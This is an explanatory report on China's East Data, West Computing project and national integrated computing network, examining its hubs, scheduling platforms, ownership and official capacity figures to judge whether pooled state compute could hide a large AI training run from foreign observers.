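# China's national integrated computing network and whether pooled state compute could hide a large AI training run

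## The East Data, West Computing project and the question of hidden training

East Data, West Computing (东数西算, *dongshu xisuan*) is a Chinese state project that steers new data centres into eight regions, several of them far inland, where land and electricity are cheaper than on the coast. The government formally launched it in February 2022, and its scope has since grown to include linking the data centres. The planned result is the national integrated computing network, a system to connect, monitor and schedule computing capacity held by many owners, including state telecom operators, technology companies and banks.

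The network raises the question of whether a state that can direct computing capacity across many data centres could train a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, without other governments learning of it during the training or soon after. Foreign governments have reason to ask because rivals' models matter to military and economic planners, and because any future treaty limiting AI training would depend on somebody being able to tell when large training takes place. The question matters most for a model that a state keeps to itself, since publishing a model reveals that it was trained.

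### Training, inference and how to count computing

A data centre is one or more buildings full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Many do ordinary work such as hosting websites, databases and payment systems. AI work runs mostly on AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Chinese statistics count this kind of capacity as "intelligent computing", separately from general-purpose computing and supercomputing. The translators of the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), describe intelligent compute as capacity optimised for AI.

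An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During a training run, chips feed text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this process often for weeks or months. The chips must constantly share their adjustments so that they all work on the same version of the model. Developers therefore prefer to put a run's chips in one place, joined by very fast links. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and it puts far less load on the network. Each request needs a few chips for a few seconds and is independent of the others, so an operator can easily spread inference across many cities.

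The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second, and one EFLOPS is 10^18, or 1,000 PFLOPS. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, peaks at roughly 1 PFLOPS in the 16-bit number format common in AI work.

An illustrative training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years on one EFLOPS of compute, or about a thousand H100s, even at full speed. A hundred EFLOPS would finish it in just under twelve days at full speed. Real runs reach only part of peak speed, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, put China's intelligent computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. On paper, the run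 would use less than a twentieth of that capacity.

An EFLOPS figure means little without its number format. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, explains that the 16-bit format (FP16) is faster and less precise than the 32-bit one (FP32). The same hardware therefore has a higher EFLOPS figure in FP16, and Chinese sources use both formats.

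### From a building plan to a network

The slogan "East Data, West Computing" is older than the project. Hanso traces it to a text that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's top economic planning agency, published in March 2020, and to a pilot that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. The first national policy followed on 28 December 2020, when the NDRC and three other central bodies issued guiding opinions, which set a direction for lower levels of government, on a "national integrated big data centre" system. *Norms to spur big data collaborations* (Ouyang, 2020) reported that the aims for 2025 included a balance between eastern and western data centres, fewer barriers to data sharing, and large data centres with a power usage effectiveness below 1.3. That ratio is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers,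 so at 1.3, cooling and other overheads add 30 percent.

In 2021 the ministries turned the idea into a building plan. The hub plan of that May, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, already described a new kind of computing network that would join data centres, cloud services and big data. Its basic principles included a warning that localities should not all rush in at once and leave supply out of step with demand. A three-year action plan in July added numbers, which Hanso lists as a national capacity of 200 EFLOPS, 60 percent use of data-centre racks, and network delays under 20 milliseconds.

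China launched the project on 17 February 2022 by approving eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters within them, according to Wang (2022), *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity*. The approval fixed the locations and let construction begin. Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* reports that the western hubs were then meant to take "cold" data, which users need rarely and without hurry, for storage, backup and offline analysis. AI was assigned to the eastern hubs, along with finance and remote healthcare.

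That division of labour had changed by late December 2023, when five authorities issued implementation opinions whose title names the national integrated computing network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) gives the headline target of putting more than 60 percent of the country's new capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025. The larger change was in how the state wanted to use the capacity. In 鄂温克族自治旗人民政府's *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an interview text from the website of a county government in Inner Mongolia, an official of the new National Data Administration defined the network as digital infrastructure for scheduling all kinds of computing resources across the country through linked national, regional, provincial and city platforms. The official also listed AI model training and inference first among the jobs that tolerate delay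 and can therefore move west.

Someone in Shanghai can train a model in Ningxia even if data take some extra milliseconds to get there, but the chips doing the training can tolerate very little delay among themselves. Splitting a run between sites is therefore a much harder engineering problem than sending the whole run to one western site, which is ordinary remote computing. The official made no claim about splitting runs.

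Some Chinese observers doubted that even the scheduling would be easy. At about this time, Party newspapers were promoting a network as accessible as water and electricity. South China Morning Post's *China amps up calls for ‘unified’ computing network to empower e-commerce* quotes Peng Peng, executive chairman of the Guangdong Society of Reform, who thought the system feasible in theory but hard to set up. He compared it to a national electric company, where connecting private power plants to the grid raises problems of safety, cost and pricing. A later action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets 2028 as the target for basic interconnection of the country's public computing capacity.

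The project has since become a higher political priority. The 14th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2021, called for an integrated system of data centres but did not mention East Data, West Computing. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the 15th, for 2026 to 2030, includes both the project and the network. The plan also groups the network with five older kinds of infrastructure as the "six networks". Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) lists the others as water, power grids, communications, urban underground pipelines and logistics, with more than 7 trillion yuan of investment expected in these and related areas in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Six Networks*, this is the first time China has run its biggest infrastructure projects as one programme,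 with completion due by 2030.

On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth that comes from innovation. National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) reports that the ninth of the nineteen items covers the computing network, alongside a national blockchain network. The short passage adds little detail, but it gives the goal higher-level backing. Ministries and agencies issued the documents of 2020 to 2023, while these guidelines come from the country's two highest policy-making bodies.

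### Eight hubs, ten clusters

"West Computing" is a slightly misleading name, since three of the eight hubs are in the east. Sources classify the other five differently. Xinhua's launch report, *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022), lists four hubs in developed regions and four in poorer ones, whereas Jin (2022), in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*, counts five western hubs. The counts differ because Chengdu-Chongqing is in the west but economically strong. The table combines the clusters on Hanso's map with the data flows that Huld takes from an NDRC explainer.

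| Hub | Clusters | Planned data flows |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Sends to Gansu and Inner Mongolia |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone (around Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing); Wuhu | Sends to Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Sends to Guizhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Receives from the Yangtze River Delta; sends to Gansu and Guizhou |
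| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Receives from Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Receives from the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Receives from Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | None in Huld's account |

The network already extends beyond these hubs. Neither Xinjiang nor Tibet was part of the 2022 launch, but Hanso found affiliated projects in both. One is a data centre in Shuanghe, 50 kilometres from the border with Kazakhstan, with a planned capacity of 5,000 PFLOPS (5 EFLOPS). The list of hubs is therefore a good guide to where most of the building should happen, but it doesn't cover every site that may end up connected.

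### The official reasons

Officials justified the project by pointing to shortages in the east, where most data centres stood. Sun Wei of the NDRC argued in China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022) that a lack of land and energy there threatened their further growth, while the west had plenty of both, especially renewable energy. The NDRC expected demand for computing to rise by more than 20 percent a year. According to the Xinhua launch report, a single very large data centre could use nearly 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average draw of about 11 megawatts. Data centres also need less cooling in cold places such as Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, where the average temperature is 8.8 degrees Celsius.

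Regional politics also played a part. Sun expected related industries to follow the data centres west and bring investment, and he compared the project to the canals and power lines that already move water and electricity across the country. In *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, a China Securities Journal report by 杨 and 何 (2022), Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, said that filling half-empty data centres in central and western China was one of the project's starting points.

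The project's published aims do not include concealment, and the closest material concerns security. The 2023 opinions include stronger protection for the hubs against intruders, with ranges for practising network attack and defence. In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, warned in the Party journal *Qiushi* that a poor supply of computing would hold back even national defence. He proposed using better networks to combine the nation's resources into "one immense supercomputer", as translated by Ginger River Review, a newsletter on Chinese policy. His stated reason is that the foreign blockade on advanced chips means China must make up in numbers what its chips lack in quality. Hanso, an outside observer, adds that the project's capacity might serve military AI, but he cites a Chinese military article on possible uses of generative AI, which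 is not evidence that the army computes in the hubs.

Silence on the point is weak evidence either way, since a government that planned to hide training would hardly announce it. But cheap power, empty racks and regional development are enough to explain the project without a secret purpose, and a government trying to hide its data centres would be unlikely to publish the names of eight regions and ten clusters. Even if planners built the network to save electricity, it could still be used to hide a training run later.

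### Hiding a site and hiding a workload

Whether pooled state compute could hide a large training run depends on whether the data centre itself must stay secret or only what it is computing. The obstacles to hiding a data centre are physical, since a large AI site needs a building, a heavy power connection, cooling equipment and many thousands of chips that somebody has to buy and deliver. The workload of a known data centre is harder to determine from outside. A foreign analyst may have the address, the owner and a good photograph of a hall in Gui'an and still not know whether its chips are training a model, answering chatbot requests or standing idle. Nuclear inspectors face a similar distinction between secret plants and secret uses of declared ones.

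East Data, West Computing makes sites easier to find, if anything, because it concentrates construction in named places and gives local officials a reason to advertise what they have built. The national integrated computing network would make it harder to tell from a site's ownership who is using it, once a platform can send one organisation's jobs to another's machines. Commercial cloud services already have this effect, but the Chinese plan would put capacity from many owners under common scheduling, with the state as organiser.

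Splitting one training run across several known data centres would also count as hiding a workload. Observers would know about every site, but not that they were all training the same model, and no single site would need to look large enough for a frontier model. To do this, a state's platforms would have to control enough AI chips at once, at sites with good enough links between them, and the sites would have to train together without losing too much speed.

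## How the state pools capacity: registration, monitoring and scheduling

To train a model on other people's machines, a state would need a list of data centres and a system that can send work to their chips, with or without the owners' agreement. Chinese ministries have published much of the design of their scheduling system. Their documents let us trace a unit of capacity, such as a few hundred AI chips in a commercial data centre, from when its operator registers to when a customer pays.

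### From registration to the bill

An operator may have to register twice, once for a census and once for a market. The census is close to compulsory. In January 2025 Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) passed on an MIIT order in *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), which asked companies to register every centre larger than 100 standard racks on the ministry's China Computing Power Platform. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, the threshold is 250 kilowatts, roughly what 200 H100s and their servers draw, so any site large enough for frontier training would be far above it.

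The short notice specifies no penalty. The NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration jointly ordered a second, stricter census. Shanghai's instructions for the 2025 census called for data as of 31 March 2025, including sites under construction or planned, the number of chips and the share made in China. They made companies responsible for the accuracy of their figures and provided for tracing bad data to its source.

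Registering to sell capacity is voluntary. MIIT sets out the procedure in its 2026 plan for interconnection nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*. A node is an online exchange for suppliers and users of computing. One national node is already running, and regional and industry nodes sit below it. An operator registers at a node's service centre, passes certification and receives a unique identifier. Once the national node has recorded the operator, the capacity joins the region's register and can enter the market.

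Under MIIT's interconnection action plan, the identifier is a code that records the owner, industry, location, type and specification of the resource on offer. The codes cover ordinary servers, supercomputers, AI chips and even software containers, so counting them does not give the number of data centres.

The action plan applies to "public" computing capacity but does not define the term. Since one of the plan's goals is to connect the public capacity of leading computing companies, "public" seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, whoever owns it. If so, a cluster that Alibaba keeps for training its own models could stay outside the scheme.

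An operator that joins must report information. The node collects it through standard interfaces from the supplier, the trading platform, the scheduler and the application that uses the computing, then passes the results to the national node. Companies build the parts that serve the market, while the local communications administration, which regulates telecoms, builds the identifier and monitoring systems. The node plan refers only to "business information" and does not list the data fields, so it is unclear from the plan whether a regulator could tell which model a customer is training.

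A user then submits a request to the service centre, which searches for suitable computing and a network route. Cloud companies, telecom carriers and the node's own operator can then resell the capacity and dispatch the job. People still do some of this work. A Xinhua feature in 贵阳日报 (2026), Guiyang's daily newspaper, describes a data centre near Chengdu where staff found capacity for a technology company's urgent training request that had come in through the system. The data centre's general manager, Liu Wu, said a scheduling platform had listed about 10,000 PFLOPS from his site.

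Billing is the least settled step. The action plan calls for carriers and cloud companies to try selling by the "card-hour", or one chip used for one hour. It leaves common rules for measuring, pricing and trading capacity to later work. Local governments give customers computing vouchers that cover part of the bill.

Shanghai's terms show what joining means for a supplier. In June 2026 the city's data bureau and communications administration called for a first group of computing partners, open to organisations legally established in the city. Accepted suppliers must connect to the city's platforms, let those platforms schedule their resources, report the type and scale of the resources, and provide stable service to local users. The partnership normally lasts at least a year. In return the city offers introductions to customers and, for partners that qualify, policy or financial support.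 The call itself sets no price, no minimum share of a supplier's capacity and no priority for government jobs. The arrangement amounts to a commercial agreement with a reporting duty, and its suppliers serve Shanghai rather than the whole country.

### Five systems with similar names

News reports often treat "the national computing platform" as a single thing. At least five systems share the field, and they do different jobs.

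| System | Organisation behind it | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and scheduling trial platform | National Data Administration, with the NDRC | Monitors data centres and makes part of their capacity schedulable |
| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT | Monitors capacity nationwide and runs an online "supermarket" for computing |
| National computing internet service platform | MIIT | Issues identifiers and connects the regional and industry nodes |
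| National Supercomputing Internet | Computer maker Sugon equips its core node | Runs customers' jobs remotely on supercomputers and AI clusters |
| China Computing Net | Peng Cheng Laboratory, with Huawei | Links AI computing centres that use different chips |

The trial platform most directly carries the name of the national integrated computing network. Global Times (2026), a Party-owned newspaper, reported, citing the National Data Administration's review of 2025, that the platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities and could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS. More than 20 scheduling organisations had joined by 28 August 2026, according to *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) from the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). By then the platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing in the FP16 format.

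In September 2026 MIIT announced that its China Computing Power Platform had achieved unified monitoring of computing across the whole country. The announcement was mainly about monitoring rather than scheduling. Lin Jing (2026) reports in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, an article for the telecom industry's newspaper, that ten provincial platforms had connected by August 2025 and that the ministry then extended the links to all 31. The platform's supermarket had more than 200 suppliers, 2,000 products and 10,000 registered business users. Lin describes a new stage of scheduling but lists speeding up the introduction of unified scheduling among the next steps, which suggests that the platform could not yet move work freely around the country.

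MIIT's interconnection plan is a separate effort. Its goals for 2026, as steps towards wider interconnection by 2028, are a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules; working national, regional and industry platforms; and links to the public capacity of the country's leading computing companies. Progress has been uneven. By September 2026 the ministry had approved 17 regional nodes, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), but approved nodes are not necessarily in service. Hubei won approval in August but did not launch its node until a conference in November. World Journal's report on that conference (2026) gives the platform's totals for the end of September: 11.98 million identifiers issued and 362 EFLOPS pooled.

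Unlike these, the National Supercomputing Internet has a large concentration of its own machines. Its core node in Zhengzhou, in central China, holds three clusters of about 10,000 AI chips each, according to the technology site IT之家 (2026). The node also connects to the national scheduling system. About 30,000 chips in one place may be more useful for training a large model than a much larger number scattered among hundreds of sites, though that depends on how powerful the chips are.

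China Computing Net is older than most of these platforms. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a paper from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes it as a grid that would distribute AI computing like a public utility. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute that the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018, leads the project with Huawei. MIIT's action plan lists this grid and the Supercomputing Internet among the platforms that still need to adopt common standards.

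### How much of the total can be scheduled

Global Times puts China's intelligent computing capacity at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The trial platform could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 percent of that if both figures count the same kind of capacity. They may not, because the national figure covers only intelligent computing, while the report describes the schedulable figure simply as "computing power". If the schedulable figure includes ordinary servers or supercomputers, the platform's share of AI capacity is below 7 percent. The 7 percent figure would understate the share if schedulable capacity is measured in FP32 and the national total in FP16.

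The state monitors a much larger share of capacity than it can schedule. In August the trial platform monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS, about two-thirds of the national total at the end of June. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) had put the share connected to the platform at about 70 percent. Neither it nor the August report in 第一财经 updates the schedulable amount. Treating the 70 percent as schedulable would overstate the state's reach about tenfold, at least on the figures for the end of 2025.

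The figure for MIIT's own pool falls in between. Its 362 EFLOPS is about 14 percent of the 2,592 EFLOPS that officials reported for the end of September 2026. Again, the two figures may not cover the same types of computing, because the ministry's identifiers also cover general-purpose computing and supercomputing. "Pooled" may also mean only that the capacity is registered and open to enquiries. The ministry's figure cannot be added to the trial platform's, because one data centre can join both.

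Even 7 percent comes to 110 EFLOPS, enough on paper to finish the illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at a third of peak speed. That estimate assumes that all of this capacity is free at once, uses compatible chips and can work together, and the published figures show none of this. Spread evenly over the 1,129 monitored facilities, the capacity would be a little under 100 PFLOPS each, about as much as a hundred H100s. The real distribution is surely uneven, and a few large sites may account for much of the total.

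### Who owns the machines, and what the state can do

Beijing can direct the state telecom carriers more easily than other data centre owners because it owns them. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run both data centres and the fibre between them. China Mobile's contracted AI data centres exceed 7 gigawatts, according to China Daily, although some may not be built yet. The carriers also have their own scheduling platforms, such as China Telecom's Xirang.

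By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, MERICS found, but private companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime led many of the projects. A centre's city name therefore doesn't reliably show who operates it. Beijing can approve or refuse projects and reward cities that follow its plans, but it has had trouble restraining local construction. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction.

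Huawei is unusual because it supplies AI chips to other owners, runs its own cloud business and helps to build China Computing Net. The state influences it largely as a customer, by deciding how much of the market is open to domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent pay for their own data centres and compete with each other for customers. MERICS doubted that companies would set competition aside to share resources, and saw a tension between state direction and market-led innovation.

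Cheap electricity is one way the state can make joining attractive. In Zhongwei a solar plant feeds a nearby computing park through four dedicated lines. Wang Kun of China Mobile told Xinhua that the arrangement saves about 100 million yuan a year compared with a site on the coast. The State Council wants planners to coordinate more data centres with the grid in this way, which gives officials more say over who gets cheap power and where.

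Companies that need credit have another reason to connect their machines to the national platforms, even if no rule compels them. *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (Guo Qian, 2026), a report for the state-run Economic Information Daily, describes a programme led by the state-owned Bank of China. With partners in insurance, investment and leasing, the bank plans to provide at least 300 billion yuan to the computing industry during 2026–2030 and to support at least 100 important AI computing centres.

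Chip policy also affects private companies. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers but that shipments had not begun. Bloomberg interpreted this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in local hardware. A month earlier, nine types of Chinese AI chip had passed a government security review, clearing the way for their use in sectors with strict security requirements. Officials can therefore influence which chips a company uses. A shift to chips from a few domestic suppliers could eventually make capacity easier to pool, but it would not by itself give the state access to a private cluster.

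### The plan for 2 trillion yuan

The same Bloomberg report describes a much more direct role for the state. People familiar with the matter said that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan (295 billion dollars) on data centres over five years. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would operate most of them and make sure they were connected. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The plan aimed to join scattered data centres into one network by 2028.

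This matters for hidden training because the state could use the carriers' new data centres without a private owner's agreement. But Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The 2 trillion yuan figure excluded spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it was unclear how the network would work alongside their data centres.

Analysts at the consultancy Trivium China thought the news overblown. *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) cites the figure of about 2 trillion yuan over five years that officials gave when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025. It also puts the sum at roughly 60 billion dollars a year, compared with the 760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to invest in 2026. Trivium's point about the total is fair, but its short note does not cover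 the parts of Bloomberg's account that would be new, above all the 80 percent target and the central role of the carriers.

There is no public sign that the government has adopted the plan in the form Bloomberg described. On the day of the report, neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme (Avcioglu, 2026, *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*). Nine days later, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play a "decisive role" in building the network (China Daily, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

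On 31 July, the commission gave a larger figure, with the money coming from a different source. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that it expected 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. The spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that computing relied mainly on investment by enterprises. The two figures may not conflict, because enterprises include the state carriers, and a total for all investors could contain a smaller state programme. However, Jiang's statement does not confirm that such a programme exists. In October, a national plan for digital development repeated the goal of building the network. A technology site's summary of the plan, 天极网's *《国家信息化"十五五"规划》印发，部署 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*, gives no budget for the network.

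### Seeing, selling and commandeering capacity

Whether the state could hide a training run depends heavily on whether it can see capacity, sell it or commandeer it. Seeing capacity means knowing who owns it, where it is and how busy it is. Selling it means sending jobs to owners who have agreed to run them for money. Commandeering it means using the machines whether or not the owner agrees.

The strongest evidence is for the state's ability to see what computing capacity exists. Two censuses and two monitoring platforms give Beijing a detailed view of the country's data centres, though company errors make it less exact than officials suggest. Foreigners get only totals and press releases.

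Owners already sell some capacity, but such sales are still limited. The Shanghai call, the ministry's supermarket and the data centre near Chengdu all involve owners offering capacity on terms they have accepted. American export controls give the state a strong reason to encourage such sales. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan, sees the network as part of an effort to get more output from hardware that China already has. A government agency could buy capacity through such a market like anyone else, perhaps through a company whose name would mean little to the data centre's staff.

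There is no published case of the state commandeering pooled capacity for a training run, and neither the action plan nor the node plan mentions requisition. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 does allow governments to requisition civilian facilities and equipment after the state has ordered mobilisation, if reserves fall short. This power would be poorly suited to a secret project because a mobilisation order is public.

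Some people in China have argued for concentrating computing on a national model. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to the country's top political advisory body, who complained in 2024 that competition among many models had spread computing too thin. He wanted the state to coordinate resources as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. That programme was also secret, but Zhang's public complaint was about wasted computing.

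The lack of a documented case is stronger evidence about private companies than about state-owned carriers. Taking over machines at Alibaba or Tencent would displace paying customers and involve many employees, some of whom might disclose it. Officials could instruct a carrier without a new law or public notice, and could use its large clusters without going through the scheduling platforms.

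## How much capacity China reports, and how to check it

China's total computing capacity limits the size of any secret training run, and the larger that capacity, the less a run would stand out. The government publishes a national total for intelligent computing every few months. Two branches of the state count capacity separately, and the number format seems to have changed over time, so outsiders have to work out which figures are comparable.

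### The official totals since 2024

| Date | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT |
| End of June 2025 | 788 | MIIT |
| Late August 2025 | 780 | National Data Administration |
| End of September 2025 | about 1,050 | Calculated from MIIT's growth rate a year later |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
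| May 2026 | about 2,080 | Calculated from Inner Mongolia's share |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT |

The jump at the top of the table probably reflects a change in accounting. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), citing MIIT, put China's total computing capacity at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the ministry's figure for intelligent computing six months later as 788 EFLOPS. China cannot plausibly have installed almost eight times its existing stock in half a year. More likely, the ministry switched from measuring capacity in FP32 to measuring it in FP16, which is faster. A factor of eight would turn the 90 EFLOPS into 720, and growth from 720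 to 788 in six months is believable.

Older figures are even harder to use. A Chinese white paper on computing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, put the country's total at 135 EFLOPS in 2020, with over 40 percent of it, or at least 54 EFLOPS, classed as "intelligent" (AI) computing. If that figure were comparable with the 90 EFLOPS for 2024, AI capacity would have grown by at most two-thirds in four years and fallen to a third of the total, while Chinese companies were buying AI chips in large numbers. The two counts almost certainly used different methods. Comparisons are reasonably safe only from mid-2025 onwards.

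Even then, it matters which agency produced each figure. In August 2025 Liu Liehong of the National Data Administration put capacity at 780,000 PFLOPS (China Daily, 2025), within about 1 percent of MIIT's number for June. The administration's annual report then put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of the year, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), published by CCPIT, the state's trade-promotion council. Xinhua's Chinese summary gives this figure in FP16. MIIT's vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, announced the figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026 at a press conference on 21 April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

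The May figure is inferred from Inner Mongolia's share of the national total. The region had 297,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing that month, "about one-seventh" of the national total according to Global Times. That implies a national total of about 2.08 million PFLOPS, but because the fraction is rounded, the true total could have been higher or lower by 100,000 PFLOPS or more.

There are two official totals for the end of June 2026. A text on the National Bureau of Statistics website (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, up 177 percent in a year, which is consistent with the 788 EFLOPS MIIT reported for June 2025. Hu Jianbo, who heads the National Institute of Data Development, a state research institute, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). His figure is about 10 percent higher.

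The difference may arise because the data agencies count about 10 percent more capacity than the ministry does. Hu's growth rate of 50.9 percent since the end of 2025 is correct only if he started from the National Data Administration's 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS). Xinhuanet's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) reports that MIIT's latest figure, 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, was up 146 percent, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS a year earlier. If the two agencies' figures formed one series, China would have added about 540 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025 and only about 290 in the next. With a 10 percent adjustment, the additions are roughly 390 and 430, which is much smoother. This is a guess, as the agencies have not explained the gap, but a growth rate that starts from one agency's figure and ends at the other's will be wrong.

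Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development forecast in November that capacity would reach nearly 10,000 EFLOPS by 2030, with inference making up 85 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Intelligent computing would then be more than 90 percent of all computing. Its share may already be close to that. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* cites Liu Liehong's total of over 3.1 million PFLOPS (3,100 EFLOPS) for all kinds of computing. On MIIT's September figure, AI chips would make up about 84 percent of that, up from a third at the end of 2024. Part of this rise is real, and part probably comes from the change of format.

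### What the total adds up

An EFLOPS total adds up the peak speeds that makers quote for all installed chips, whether or not the chips are in use. Estimates of how much they are used differ widely. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports MIIT's figure of 71.4 percent for all computing facilities, while Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos* attributes a figure of 36.8 percent for intelligent capacity in 2025 to a research institute under the same ministry.

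The national total also treats different chips as interchangeable. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits, and its peak is about 0.15 PFLOPS in FP16, so nearly seven H20s count the same as one H100. They are less suited to training a large model, because seven slower chips have to exchange far more data with each other to do the same work. The total therefore includes chips that an operator would never choose for a frontier run.

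Converting the total into H100-equivalents makes it easier to compare with foreign data centres. Dividing the end-of-2025 total of 1.59 million PFLOPS by 0.99 PFLOPS, the H100's FP16 peak in Nvidia's specifications, gives about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The same calculation gives about 2.6 million for MIIT's September 2026 figure.

The division works only if both numbers are in the same format. The next table shows what 1.59 million PFLOPS would mean under different guesses about the format.

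| Assumed format | Peak speed of one H100 | H100s needed to reach 1.59 million PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 PFLOPS | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.99 PFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 0.067 PFLOPS | 24 million |
| 64-bit (FP64) | 0.034 PFLOPS | 47 million |

The FP32 and FP64 rows are not credible because China cannot buy or make tens of millions of such chips. The 8-bit row is more of a problem because it is believable. Nvidia also quotes 1.98 PFLOPS for the H100 in FP16, assuming the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which is rarely possible in training. An operator that entered this figure in the census would double its reported capacity without adding any chips. It is not known whether any operators do this.

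### The "dark pool" and the TOP500

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, compared the March figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the Chinese machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article reported that some experts saw a "dark pool" of computing thousands of times larger than the public reports suggest.

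Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives about 0.3 EFLOPS. This is apparently the combined score of all the Chinese systems then on the TOP500 list, since the fastest known one scored below 0.1. Owners choose whether to submit machines to the TOP500, which was not meant to count a country's AI data centres. Each machine must run the Linpack test in 64-bit arithmetic, so the list records measured speed rather than theoretical peak. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. A ministry's total for AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) would therefore be far larger than the list's total.

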